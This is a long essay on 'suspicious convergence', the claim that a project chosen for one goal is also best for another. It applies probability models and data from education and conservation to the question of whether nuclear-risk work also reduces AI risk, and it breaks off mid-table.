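# Suspicious convergence: judging claims that one project helps several causes

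## What the worry is and which claims it touches

Suspicious convergence is the claim that something a person already favoured for one goal is also best, or nearly best, for a different goal, when this is unlikely and bias would explain the claim. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how money or a career can do the most good. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) names global health and animal welfare as the movement's classic causes and urges it to take on the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence. When priorities shift in this way, people who have spent years on one project have good reason to hope that it also serves the newly important cause, and some conclude that it does.

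The usual starting point is a short dialogue by Gregory Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. Oliver has just argued that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare. Oliver answers that the opera happens to be best for human welfare too. (Lewis published the essay in January 2016, although some copies of Lewis's essay carry the date August 2023.)

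Eleanor has grounds for doubt before she hears a single fact about opera. Her reasoning runs in steps:

1. The best project for one goal is rarely the best for a different goal.
2. People who are attached to a project often find reasons to think well of it, whether or not the reasons are good.
3. So when someone attached to a project announces that it wins on a second goal as well, attachment is a likelier explanation than discovery.

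The argument needs both premises. Improbability alone does not make a report suspect. Readers believe a newspaper about last night's winning lottery number, although that number had one chance in millions, because the editor had no stake in it. Bias alone is not much reason for doubt either, since an enthusiast who says that opera is good for singers is probably right. Lewis supports the first premise with everyday comparisons and the second with what he had seen among effective altruists, himself included. He measured neither, so the argument's strength in a given case depends on how rare double winners are there and how strong the attachment is.

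### No, weak and strong convergence

To show why double winners are rare, Lewis asks the reader to picture a chart of the option set, meaning all the projects that the same money could have paid for. Each option is a dot, placed by its score on goal X along one axis and its score on goal Y along the other.

If the dots show no pattern, an option's score on X doesn't help predict its score on Y. Lewis calls this no convergence. In strong convergence, the dots fall on a rising straight line, so the score on X determines the score on Y, and the best option for X is also the best for Y. Weak convergence is between these, with the dots forming a loose ellipse. Options that do well on X tend to do well on Y, but there are many exceptions. Statisticians describe the same range with a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. No convergence corresponds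 to 0 and strong convergence to 1. Lewis has no name for the negative range, where options that help one goal tend to harm the other, but Oliver's claim would be even harder to believe there.

Lewis thinks that most pairs of good causes converge weakly. What helps the global poor, for example, is broadly good for the far future. Even rival moral theories agree about most ordinary cases. A Kantian, who judges acts by duty, and a utilitarian, who judges them by their effects on welfare, both condemn assault, theft and lying. But the best option by one standard is usually not the best by another, and Lewis gives two reasons for this.

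The first is chance. How good an option is for goal Y depends partly on factors other than those that make it good for X. Many options are nearly as good for X as the best one, so at least one of them is likely to do exceptionally well on those other factors and be better for Y. For example, the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players, although a fast serve helps, and the people with the highest IQ scores are not the richest, although people with higher scores tend to be richer.

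Trade-offs are the other reason. In the general population, people who run fast also tend to throw far, because both depend on fitness. Elite athletes train for one or the other, so the two abilities are less closely linked among them. Similarly, a charity may have become the best at one thing at the expense of everything else, so its excellence at one goal may be a poor reason to expect excellence at another.

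An option that comes top for two goals is less surprising when there are few options, when scores on the two goals are highly correlated, or when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few options are many times better than the typical one. (Lewis credits the last point to Owen Cotton-Barratt.) If Eleanor could only give to the opera or punch people in the face, the opera would come top for nearly any goal, but donors usually have many more options.

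Oliver's finding about the arts is still some evidence about human welfare. Someone who knew only that the opera is best for the arts should name it as their best guess for human welfare too. But when there are thousands of rivals, a guess can be more likely than any other and still be almost certainly wrong. Eleanor can also look for welfare directly, which Oliver has not done, just as a coach choosing a relay team would time the runners rather than measure how far they can throw. Lewis allows an exception where direct estimates of the second goal are so poor that the proxy tracks the truth more closely. This exception will matter to anyone whose second goal lies far in the future, but they have to argue for it, because the difficulty of measuring that goal also makes it difficult to show that the proxy is a good one.

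### Four claims of rising strength

"The project is good for the other goal too" can mean several things, and the argument bears on them very unequally. Four versions are worth keeping apart:

1. The project helps the second goal at all.
2. It helps the second goal substantially.
3. It is near-best for the second goal.
4. It is best for the second goal.

The weakest version claims only a co-benefit, an effect on a goal other than the one for which the funder chose the project. Co-benefits are common, and it would be strange if an opera house did nothing for anybody's welfare. Weak convergence is also compatible with a substantial effect. Lewis says that what is best for one cause will probably be pretty good for another, and concludes that people working on different causes should generally support one another. His argument starts to count against claims that a project is "near-best" for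 another cause, and is strongest against claims that it is "best".

"Near-best" needs a definition, because it can mean either that a project ranks in the top 1% of options or that it achieves some stated fraction of what the best option achieves. When scores are heavy-tailed, a project can rank in the top 1% and still do far less good than the best. Suppose there are a thousand options, the best does 100 units of good and the tenth best does 5. The tenth is in the top 1%, but a donor who picks it over the best gives up 95% of the good they could have done.

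Lewis's example of the vegan diet shows that stronger claims of convergence deserve more suspicion. Some people hold that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. Lewis finds it hard to believe that one diet is best in all four ways, and thinks it would be surprising if the healthiest possible diet contained no animal products at all. He has little objection to the more modest claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, generally better than meat-eating for the environment and health, somewhat worse on taste, and clearly superior overall. This claim supports the same diet but requires much less coincidence to be true.

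A reader of the essay raised a good objection to this example. "Vegan diet" covers a large class of diets, which can easily include the best diet for animals, the best for the environment and the best for taste, even if no single diet is all three. In what reads as his own reply, Lewis conceded that the vegan case does not follow neatly from his statistics. It is no great surprise for one type of diet to come out best repeatedly if there are only a handful of broad types, and treating the types as large classes also makes the result less surprising. He maintained a weaker point, that vegan diets are a minority of all possible diets, so their coming out best on four unrelated measures still needs explaining. The objection also applies to "nuclear policy work", because a claim about that class may be true while the same claim about any particular grant is false.

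Each version of the claim can justify a different decision about a joint project, meaning one that its supporters defend by its effects on two goals. If the project helps the second goal at all, that may break a tie between two projects that serve the first goal equally well, but it doesn't justify spending money set aside for the second goal. If the effect is substantial, a funder who cares about both goals might choose the project over a rival that is slightly better for the first. The project competes for the second goal's own budget only if it is near-best for that goal, meaning that it achieves a large fraction of what the best option achieves. Its rivals for that budget are specialist projects, each the best available for one goal and chosen for that goal alone. A funder who cares only about the second goal could ignore the specialists and give everything to the joint project only if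 it is the best option for that goal. Advocates go wrong most easily when they offer evidence for a weaker version and ask for a decision that needs a stronger one.

### Careers and causes that outlived their reasons

Lewis's targets were similar claims made within effective altruism, where hardly anyone defends the opera. People choose a career for ordinary reasons, then discover effective altruism, adopt its far more demanding standard, and conclude that the career they already have is still the best one for them. Supporters of global poverty or animal charities come to accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly, but conclude that those charities are still the best place to give, now because of their long-run effects. Enthusiasts for anti-ageing research or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) conclude that work that might lengthen their own lives is also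 one of the best ways to help the world.

In these cases, people kept the same choice after their reasons for it changed. A new view of what matters most should change at least some conclusions about where to give and what to work on. Lewis is suspicious when it changes none, though he does not say that the choices must be wrong. Not everyone who keeps an old cause is making a convergence claim. A donor may keep funding treatment for tropical diseases because she rejects the case for prioritizing the far future, or because she gives great weight to the wide moral agreement that such diseases are bad. The argument does not apply to her because she has not claimed that treating these diseases is the best thing for the far future.

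Another reader described a harder case, that of animal advocates influenced by Brian Tomasik, who writes about the risk of vast future suffering. They hold that spreading concern for animals is the most important thing to do for the far future, because it would help prevent the worst outcomes. These advocates can state a pathway, the chain of causes that leads from a project to a goal, which critics can then test. Stating a pathway does not by itself show that the charities they already supported are the best at spreading that concern.

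Lewis admitted that he had made such arguments himself, in favor of work on global poverty, and he doubted that his decision to stay in medicine was based on the merits. He could think of no good examples from far-future causes, which he attributed to his own bias or to the obscurity of those causes. A reader later offered one, the claim that building enormous language models is good for advancing AI and also the best thing for making AI safe.

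For many effective altruists, AI now has the role that the far future has in Lewis's examples. The essay *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025) defends work on other causes, including nuclear risk, against the view that it would be pointless if very powerful AI arrived soon. One reader agreed with much of the essay but worried that such reasoning lets people justify small adjustments to what they were already doing. The reader wrote that people ask whether their work is useless in light of AI, when they should ask whether they could do substantially more good with something else. These two questions correspond to the bottom and top of the scale of claims above.

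### Why a biased person can be right, and why bias still counts

Even if Eleanor is correct and Oliver is biased, the opera could still be good for human welfare, or even the best thing for it. Similarly, an accountant who badly wants the books to balance may still have added them up correctly. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is the genetic fallacy.

Lewis nevertheless treats bias as evidence because it affects how much weight testimony deserves. We ordinarily take someone's assertion as some evidence that a claim is true, because people assert true things more readily than false ones. Bias weakens that link. Lewis gives the example of a friendly Christian apologist who presents the case for believing in God to someone undecided. Each of her arguments may be honest, but she has chosen which ones to present, so the impression they leave will be a poor guide to the overall balance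 of reasons. A listener who finds her persuasive should allow for that selection and be somewhat less convinced.

The discount for bias has a limit. In the extreme case, Oliver would have praised the opera whatever the facts were, so his praise gives Eleanor no evidence and she should return to what she believed before he spoke. She should still think the opera is unlikely to be best for human welfare, because one option is rarely best for two causes. Oliver's bias only removes a reason to think otherwise. She should also still think the opera probably does human welfare some good, since that was likely all along. A biased speaker's weak claim can therefore deserve belief even when his strong claim does not.

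Lewis accepts that it can be reasonable to dismiss a partisan unheard. It is hard to estimate how far to discount a partisan's arguments, and what remains of them may not justify the time or the risk of error. On the whole, though, he advises Eleanor to keep talking to Oliver, because she may be mistaken about him, third parties may be listening, Oliver may yet change his mind, and even slanted arguments can contain facts she did not know. Lewis is more doubtful about accusing Oliver to his face, because Oliver can easily reply that Eleanor's own idea of the good is too narrow. Someone who discounts every opponent as biased will also become more fixed in her own opinions, which is the fault she set out to avoid. The signs that distinguish honest discovery from motivated reasoning therefore need separate study, where motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing reasons in favour of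 a conclusion one wants.

### Nuclear risk and AI risk

Some people defend work against nuclear war partly for its effect on AI risk. A nuclear war could begin by accident, miscalculation or intent, and Giving What We Can, in *Longview Philanthropy Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, warns donors that famine, fallout and the collapse of infrastructure could threaten billions of people beyond those who die in the first days. An AI catastrophe is a civilisation-scale disaster caused by the loss of control or the misuse of advanced AI. AlgorithmWatch's critical study, *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), describes how those who fear such a catastrophe speak of human extinction or subjugation, which they think dwarfs all other problems. To a donor who agrees with them, even a slight reduction in AI risk could be worth more than everything a project does about nuclear weapons, so a nuclear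 funder has a motive to claim one. Money adds to the motive. A consortium of nuclear funders received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and funded 12 projects, for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a single funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave about $34 million in 2025, of which 86%, or roughly $29 million, went to AI. In *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, Michael Aird (2022) wrote that two people had told him their organisations saw benefits for other causes, including AI, as a major argument for doing nuclear work. Aird thought the argument important, but feared that he and his colleagues overrated it because they were "already interested in nuclear risk for other reasons".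 The claim that nuclear work reduces AI risk is also easy to confuse with the claim that work on AI's effects reduces nuclear risk. The fund described in Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* has a particular focus on the "AI-nuclear intersection", meaning the effect of AI on the stability of nuclear deterrence. A grant of that kind may make nuclear war less likely without changing the chance of an AI catastrophe.

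## How likely one project is to be near-best for two goals

Eleanor's first premise was that the best project for one goal is rarely the best for another, but Lewis did not say how rarely. We can use probability theory to calculate this if we specify the number of options and how closely the two goals are related. The result is a reasonable starting probability for a claim about a project's second benefit when we know only that the project came top on the first goal. Other facts about the project can then raise or lower that probability.

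### Unrelated goals

Suppose there are N options, and an option's score on the first goal gives no information about its score on the second. The best option for the first goal is then equally likely to have any of the N ranks on the second. It has a 1/N chance of being best for the second goal too, and a k/N chance of being in the top k. With a thousand options, that is 0.1% for first place and 1% for the top ten. These chances depend only on how the options rank, so the distribution of scores doesn't affect them.

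If Lewis is right that most pairs of good causes converge weakly, these figures are too low for most claims, by an amount that depends on the correlation.

### Correlated goals

The usual model of weak convergence gives each option two scores that follow the bell curve, or normal distribution. Each score is the option's distance from the average in standard deviations, the ordinary unit of spread. If the correlation between the two scores is r, then

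second score = r × first score + √(1 − r²) × luck

where "luck" stands for everything that affects the second goal and has nothing to do with the first. It is a separate draw from the bell curve, and the multiplier in front of it keeps the spread of second scores at one standard deviation.

The project that wins on the first goal has a very high first score, but its luck on the second still averages zero. Its expected second score is therefore r times the expected maximum, which is the average score of the best of N options. No exact formula exists for that maximum. The online guide *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of estimating it and gives 1.54 standard deviations for ten options and 2.51 for a hundred. One of its approximations, due to Elfving, gives 3.24 for a thousand.

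If a thousand options have scores on two goals with a correlation of 0.5, the best option for the first goal scores about 3.24 standard deviations above average on that goal. Its expected score on the second goal is half that, 1.62. Roughly 5% of all options score higher than 1.62, so it typically ranks around 50th for the second goal, which is good but far from the best.

A top-1% finish takes a score above 2.33, which about ten options in a thousand achieve. The winner's second score varies around an average of 3.24r. Luck contributes 1 − r² to the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The maximum also varies from one set of a thousand to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, which adds roughly 0.12r². At r = 0.5, the total variance is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.88. The threshold is therefore 0.80 standard deviations above the winner's expected score, and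 a normal variable exceeds its mean by at least that much about 21% of the time.

The chance that one option ranks first for both goals needs a different calculation, because the winner has to beat all 999 others rather than a fixed threshold. *Probabilities of concurrent extremes* (Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev, 2015) gives an exact formula, developed for questions such as whether a single storm caused the record rainfall at two weather stations. Let F be the probability that a randomly chosen option scores lower than a given option on both goals. If there are N options, the chance that all the others do so is F^(N − 1). Averaging this over the given option's possible scores gives the chance that it wins on both goals, and multiplying by N gives the chance that any option does. The third column of figures below gives numerical approximations of this formula.

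| Correlation | Expected second score | Typical place out of 1,000 | Chance of first place | Chance of top 1% by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500th | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 165th | about 1% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 50th | 4–5% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 5th | about 20% | 65% |

Even a modest correlation between the goals greatly improves the odds. At 0.5, the best project for one goal is about twenty times as likely to be in the top 1% for the other as it would be if the goals were unrelated, although the odds are still nearly four to one against it. At 0.8, it is more likely than not to be in the top 1%. So a sceptic can't dismiss a claim that a project is near-best for both goals just by calling it too much of a coincidence. The sceptic also has to argue that the correlation is low, which should be settled by measurement.

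The table assumes that the project came first on its original goal, which advocates can seldom show. If it came tenth out of a thousand, its score on that goal was about 2.33, and at a correlation of 0.5 its chance of reaching the top 1% on the second goal falls from 21% to about 9%. Someone who says "this is one of the best nuclear projects, so it is probably one of the best AI projects" should start from the lower figure, even if we grant the correlation.

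Statisticians have long studied these questions. When options are ranked by their first score, an option's second score is called a concomitant. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, derived the distribution of a concomitant's rank in small samples and tabulated the normal case. They found that formulas for very large samples need only small corrections even when N is modest.

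### Why double winners disappear as options multiply

With two options whose scores on the two goals have a correlation of 0.5, the same option is best for both goals two times out of three. With more options, the correlation must be much higher for one option to be likely to be best for both. In the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a 50% chance of this requires a correlation of about 0.78 with ten options and 0.91 with a hundred.

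If scores on two goals are normally distributed with a correlation below 1, the chance that one option is best for both goes to zero as the number of options, N, grows. This follows from work by Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, on the largest value of each measure in paired data. As de Carvalho and Ramos (2012) explain in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, the test is to pick a high threshold and check how often an option above it on one measure is also above it on the other. If that proportion shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, the two maxima become independent in the limit. Sibuya observed that it does shrink to zero for normal scores with any such correlation.

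The reason is chance, as Lewis illustrated in an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2014). Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are independent. Among ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, probably none will stand out in conscientiousness. For every ten such people, there are about 500 who are three standard deviations above average in intelligence. Of these, about eleven should be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and each will be richer than a typical member of the original ten.

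Adding options makes a double winner rarer, as the formula for the second score shows. If M is the expected maximum score, the first goal's winner needs about M to win on the second goal too. Its expected score there is only rM, so the remaining (1 − r)M has to come from luck. The standard deviation of luck is √(1 − r²) however many options there are, while M keeps growing, so with enough options luck is very unlikely to make up the difference.

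As the number of options, N, grows, the chance that one option is best for two positively correlated goals falls, but more slowly than 1/N. Some readers of Sibuya's result have taken it too far. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* concludes that this chance approaches 1/N and that the advantage from a given correlation fades as options multiply. In its own simulations, the advantage grows. At a correlation of 0.25, one of two options is best for both goals 58% of the time, 1.16 times the 50% expected for unrelated goals. With twenty options, this happens 11.1% of the time, 2.2 times the 5% expected.

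The size of the gap determines how fast the chance of a double winner falls. Measured in standard deviations of luck, the gap is M√((1 − r)/(1 + r)), and for large N, M² is close to twice the natural logarithm of N. Under the bell curve, the chance therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to N raised to the power −(1 − r)/(1 + r). The same rate follows from the measures of dependence that de Carvalho and Ramos review. At r = 0.5 the power is −1/3, so multiplying the number of options by a thousand cuts the chance about tenfold. With a million options the chance is still around 0.4%, thousands of times higher than if the goals were unrelated.

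As the number of options grows, the best option for the first goal becomes less likely to be the best for the second, but more likely to be in the top 1% for it. At the same correlation of 0.5, the chance of a top-1% finish rises from 21% with a thousand options to about 55% with a million. The best of a larger set tends to have a higher first score, which raises its expected second score, while the score needed to beat 99% of options stays at 2.33. A reader of Lewis's earlier essay suggested that the chance of reaching any fixed percentile might approach certainty as options multiply, which is correct for normal scores with a positive correlation. The number of alternatives is therefore a reason to doubt that a project is best for both goals, but not that it is in the top 1% for both.

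### From places to amounts of good

The value of being in the top 1% depends on how much the options differ. A common model of a heavy-tailed spread is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of cost-effectiveness follows a bell curve. If each standard deviation on the logarithmic scale multiplies cost-effectiveness by ten, an option one standard deviation above the median does ten times as much good per dollar as the median option, and an option two above does a hundred times as much.

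With a thousand options and a correlation r of 0.5, now measured between the logarithms of the options' values, the best option for the first goal typically scores 1.62 standard deviations above average on the second goal, and the best option for the second goal scores 3.24. If each standard deviation is a factor of 10, the gap of 1.62 is a factor of about 42, so the first goal's winner typically achieves about 2.4% of what the best option achieves for the second goal. If the spread is half as wide on the log scale, each standard deviation is a factor of about 3.2 and the share is about 15%. For a thousand options and any r, the typical share is 10^(−3.24(1 − r)) with the wider spread and the square root of that with the narrower one.

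| Correlation | Typical share of the best, factor of 10 per standard deviation | Typical share of the best, factor of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 47% |

A project can rank near the top for a goal and still do much less good than the best option. At a correlation of 0.8, the project that is best for the first goal has a 65% chance of being in the top 1% for the second, but with the wider spread it typically does less than a quarter of the good that the second goal's best option would do. Adding more options widens this gap. With a million options and a correlation of 0.5, the project is more likely than not to be in the top 1% for the second goal, but it typically does only about 0.4% as much good as the best option.

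These typical shares are geometric means, which suit quantities that vary by multiples. The ordinary average is higher, at around 13% in the example with 2.4%, because in a minority of cases the project that is best for the first goal is also at or near the top for the second. An advocate could fairly cite the ordinary average, since a funder willing to gamble cares about those lucky cases. But the funder would still do much better by looking directly for the best option for the second goal, provided they have some way of recognising it.

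A factor of ten per standard deviation is only an illustration, and the actual spread among nuclear or AI projects has to be estimated from evidence. If projects differed little in what they achieve, choosing the 50th best would lose little, and hardly anyone would need to worry about convergence.

### Whether heavy tails make double winners likelier

Lewis argues in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* that heavy tails make a double winner more likely, because a heavy-tailed scatterplot stretches out and narrows to a point at the top right. This claim is worth testing. If it is generally true, it helps advocates of joint projects a good deal, because people who compare charities often say that cost-effectiveness is heavy-tailed.

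It is false as a general statement. Dombry and colleagues point out that transforming the scores doesn't change the chance of a double winner, as long as the options keep their order on each goal. Replacing every normal score with ten to the power of that score makes the tails very heavy but leaves each option's rank unchanged. The lognormal options above therefore have the same 4–5% chance of producing a double winner as the normal ones. The plot doesn't sharpen to a point either. At a correlation of 0.5, the extreme lognormal options tend to lie close to one of the axes, because an option that is enormous on one goal is usually much smaller on the other.

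Projects that are near-best for both goals can be common if the goals share a cause whose extremes are large enough to outweigh everything else. Suppose a project's benefit for each goal comes from either a shared cause, such as how many governments it influences, or a cause specific to that goal, whichever is larger. Suppose also that all three causes are heavy-tailed in the strict sense of following a power law, so that a result ten times as large is rarer by the same factor anywhere in the tail. Dombry and colleagues give a general formula for models of this type, and the answer in this case is easy to work out.

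Let w be the probability that the winner on a single goal wins because of the shared cause. When there are very many options, one option wins on both goals if the largest shared effect beats the largest separate effect on each goal. These three effects have relative strengths of w, 1 − w and 1 − w, so the chance that the shared effect beats both others is its strength divided by the total, or w/(2 − w). If the shared cause accounts for half of single-goal wins, the same option wins on both goals a third of the time. If it accounts for a fifth, the chance is 11%, and if it accounts for nine-tenths, 82%.

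Unlike in the normal case, this chance does not fall to zero as the number of options grows. With N options it is p + (1 − p)/N, where p is the limiting value. If p = 1/3, the chance with a thousand options is less than a tenth of a percentage point above the limit. Dombry and colleagues prove that the limit is zero only if the largest values on the two measures become independent. *Concomitants of extremes* (1998) studies the same limit for other kinds of dependence.

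A shared cause can also support the advocates' claim more strongly than this, or not at all. The reader who made the suggestion about percentiles also warned that Lewis's pattern might depend on how the data arise, and proposed a small experiment. It draws a factor from the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, and adds normal noise to produce the outcome. The largest factor then nearly always produces the largest outcome, because normal noise is tiny next to an extreme Cauchy value. If the noise is heavy-tailed and the factor is normal instead, the relationship at the top vanishes.

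A heavy-tailed shared cause is not enough by itself, either. Suppose each benefit is the product of a shared factor and a separate one, both lognormal. The logarithms of the two benefits are then normal scores with a correlation below 1, so Sibuya's result applies and the chance of a double winner again goes to zero. For that chance not to vanish, the shared factor must have heavier tails than the separate ones or, when effects compete as in the simple model, tails at least as heavy.

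Lewis's statement therefore holds in a narrower form. An advocate who appeals to heavy tails has to name a factor that serves both goals, and give a reason to think that its extremes matter more than those of the factors that affect each goal separately. Pointing out that some projects are hundreds of times better than others isn't enough, since that would be equally true if the two goals had no factor in common.

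### When the largest total comes from one goal

Supporters of a joint project may stop claiming that it is best for either goal and claim only that its combined benefit is the largest. Whether such a project is likely to be good for both goals depends on the tails of the distributions of project benefits.

If benefits are normally distributed and independent, a project with a high total across two goals is more likely to be moderately high on both than extreme on one, because extreme scores are so rare. A reader of *Why the tails come apart* illustrated this by imagining that basketball skill is the sum of height and agility, both normal and independent, and considering players whose total exceeds four standard deviations. The probability of exceeding two on both traits is about 5.2 in 10,000, some sixteen times the probability of exceeding four on one and being at least average on the other,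 which is about 0.3 in 10,000. Among a thousand projects with independent normal benefits for two goals, the one with the largest total averages about 2.29 standard deviations above the mean on each, which is good for both goals and would rank it around eleventh on each list.

Now suppose the benefits are independent and lognormal, with a factor of ten per standard deviation, and are measured in units of what the typical project achieves. A total of 1,000 could come almost entirely from one goal, which takes a score of three standard deviations on either goal and has a probability of about 0.27%. It could also come from 500 on each goal, which takes a score of 2.7 standard deviations on both and has a probability of about 0.0012%. The first case is more than 200 times as likely. This is an example of the principle of a single big jump, which says that when the sum of independent heavy-tailed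 quantities is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.

The project with the largest total is then usually outstanding for one goal and ordinary for the other. In the lognormal example, a total in the thousands would typically include about one unit from the second goal, the same as a project picked at random. Under these assumptions, a funder who adds up benefits for nuclear risk and AI risk and picks the highest sum should expect to pick something very like a specialist project. It would be a joint project only in the weak sense that it has some effect on the second goal.

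The result assumes that the two benefits are independent as well as heavy-tailed. If one shared cause drove most of both benefits, the same project would do an enormous amount for both goals. The result also assumes that the benefits are on a comparable scale. If one goal matters far more than the other, as AI risk does to some donors, the more important goal will account for most of the total even more often.

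### What the model leaves out

The calculations assume that a single correlation describes the whole option set. If the leading options rank highly because of the trade-offs Lewis describes, the chance of a double winner is lower than the table gives for the overall correlation.

The correlation among leading projects can be weak, though, even when there is no trade-off between the goals. These projects have a narrow range of scores on the first goal, which removes most of the variation due to that goal but leaves the variation due to luck unchanged. If scores are normally distributed and the overall correlation is 0.5, the correlation among the top tenth on the first goal is only about 0.23. If someone measures the correlation only among projects that already have funding and uses it in the table, double winners will look rarer than they are.

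Mixing different kinds of project can also change the correlation. Readers of *Why the tails come apart* noted that a relationship can point one way within groups and the other way between them. One pointed out that less religious countries tend to be healthier, yet within some rich countries religious people live longer. The options for reducing AI risk include both nuclear projects and projects designed for AI risk from the outset. Among nuclear projects, the better ones for nuclear risk might well be the better ones for AI risk. But the AI projects presumably do far more for AI risk and little about nuclear weapons, so the correlation across all the options could be close to zero or negative. If it were −0.3, the best of a thousand options for one goal would have about a three in ten thousand chance of being in the top 1% for the other. The correlation among nuclear projects is therefore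 evidence about which nuclear project is best for AI risk, but a donor with money set aside for AI risk needs to compare that project with all the other options.

The model also takes the list of options as given and the scores as accurate. A very short list, or one chosen with both goals in mind, can justify a much higher starting probability. Real funders have only estimates of the scores, and the project with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly because its score was overestimated.

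Finally, hardly anyone knows r, and looking up a single best guess in the table can mislead. If correlations of 0 and 0.8 seem equally likely, their average is 0.4, which gives about a 13% chance of a top-1% finish. But the right calculation averages the chances for the two correlations, 1% and 65%, and gives 33%. High correlations raise the chance by more than low ones reduce it, so this uncertainty favours the advocate. It also makes evidence about the correlation valuable, because learning which value is correct would move the probability to either 1% or 65%.

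## How often one option wins on two measures in real data

No one seems to have scored a large set of charitable or policy projects on two goals and counted how many are near-best for both, or measured the correlation between what projects do for nuclear risk and what they do for AI risk. But researchers in some other fields have scored the same options on two outcomes. The cases below, from schooling in poor countries, land conservation, and air pollution and climate, show how the best options for one goal perform on a related goal.

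### Attendance and learning

School funders want children both to attend and to learn. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, has collected costs and results for both aims. *Cost-Effectiveness Measurement in Development* (Evans and Popova, 2014) uses J-PAL's data to rank 11 programmes by extra years of attendance per $100 and 14 programmes by test-score gains per $100, measured in standard deviations and added up over all the children reached.

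One programme comes first on both lists, for school attendance and for test scores. Parents in Madagascar attended a meeting about how earnings rise with education. Every $100 spent on this bought 20.6 years of attendance, against 12.5 for the next best programme, deworming in Kenya. It also bought 118 standard deviations of test scores, against 35 for the next best, a Kenyan scheme that sorted pupils into classes by achievement.

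Four programmes are on both lists:

| Programme | Years of attendance per $100 | Test-score gain per $100 | Test-score gain per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings information, Madagascar | 20.60 (1st of 11) | 118.34 (1st of 14) | 0.20 |
| Village schools, Afghanistan | 1.51 (4th) | 2.13 (9th) | 0.59 |
| Merit scholarships for girls, Kenya | 0.16 (8th) | 1.38 (12th) | 0.27 |
| Smallest conditional cash transfers, Malawi | 0.09 (9th) | 0.06 (14th) | 0.20 |

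The programmes rank in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance only once in 24 times. The last column helps explain why one programme leads on both. The Madagascar meetings raised a child's test scores no more than the Malawi transfers did, but they produced about 2,000 times as much learning per dollar because they cost about 17 cents a child, while the transfers cost over $300. Both measures depend on cost, so a very cheap programme that does anything useful for attendance and learning will tend to lead on both. Anyone who claims that one option wins on two measures needs to name a shared factor like low cost.

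The agreement is also partly due to how Evans and Popova built the lists. They ranked only programmes with statistically significant effects, which left 14 of the 27 that J-PAL had assessed for learning and 11 of the 16 it had assessed for attendance. A programme that raised attendance but not test scores is therefore missing from the learning list, when it should be near the bottom. For example, the original trial of deworming in Kenya found that treated children came to school more, but it found no evidence of higher test scores.

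Without the Madagascar programme, deworming would lead on attendance and the Kenyan sorting scheme on learning, and neither appears on the list for the other goal. The best remaining programme with a score on both is the Afghan village schools, which achieve 12% as much as deworming for attendance and 6% as much as the sorting scheme for learning.

Cash transfers show even more clearly that a programme can reliably help a goal and still be a poor way to pursue it. J-PAL's *Reducing costs to increase school participation* (2019) reviews 31 randomised trials, and conditional cash transfers raised school participation in all 18 trials that tested them. Per dollar, though, the Malawi transfers add less than 0.5% as much attendance as the Madagascar meetings. J-PAL advises governments to treat such transfers mainly as social assistance that also raises attendance.

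Deworming may do more for learning than its first test scores suggested. J-PAL's *Deworming to increase school attendance* reports that treated girls passed the secondary school entrance exam at a rate 9.6 percentage points above the comparison group's 41%. It also reports that children who were infants when their older siblings took the pills had better memory, vocabulary and reasoning a decade later, by an amount equal to half a year of school. A second benefit can therefore appear long after the first evaluation ends. These results still don't show how deworming ranks against rival programmes on learning, because that would require following those programmes for as long.

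Even with randomised trials, first place is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the Madagascar programme runs from 1.1 to 40.1 years of attendance per $100, while the interval for deworming runs from 5.1 to 19.9. If the errors are normal and independent, there is about a 74% chance that the Madagascar programme truly beats deworming on attendance, and about a two in three chance that it truly leads on both lists. Both figures are probably too high, since chance has usually helped a programme that ranks first. Differences in costs add to the uncertainty. Evans and Popova recalculated the results of a remedial teaching programme in India, changing only the tutors' pay. At the pay of community teachers in Niger, the learning gain per $100 rose from 3.07 to 4.30, and at Nepalese pay it fell to 0.38.

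A ministry that cares about both years of schooling and learning can combine them into one score. Angrist, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently*, did this for more than 200 evaluations in 52 countries, using years of schooling adjusted for how much children learn in them. They found some programmes that are orders of magnitude more cost-effective than business as usual. A funder with both goals needs such a ranking, but a programme may rank high mostly because it improves one of them.

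### Species, carbon and water

Conservation planners can compare many more options, because they can divide a region or the whole world into small areas and score each one. *Mapping the planet's critical natural assets* (2022) identifies the land that matters most for twelve local benefits and for two global ones, stored carbon and the moisture that plants return to the air. *Potential Distribution Modeling and Conservation Gap Identification* (2025) compares the best habitat for ten rare plants in the Chinese province of Hubei with the land there that stores the most carbon. *Spatial analysis of ecosystem service relationships* identifies land in the top two-fifths for both holding soil and yielding water, in a region where landowners can be paid to protect water supplies.

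The table gives the overlap in each case. The last column is the overlap we would expect if the goals were unrelated, which is the share of all land that is good for the second goal. For the last row, we assume that the top two-fifths counts as good for carbon too.

| Land chosen for | Also good for | Actual overlap | Overlap if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
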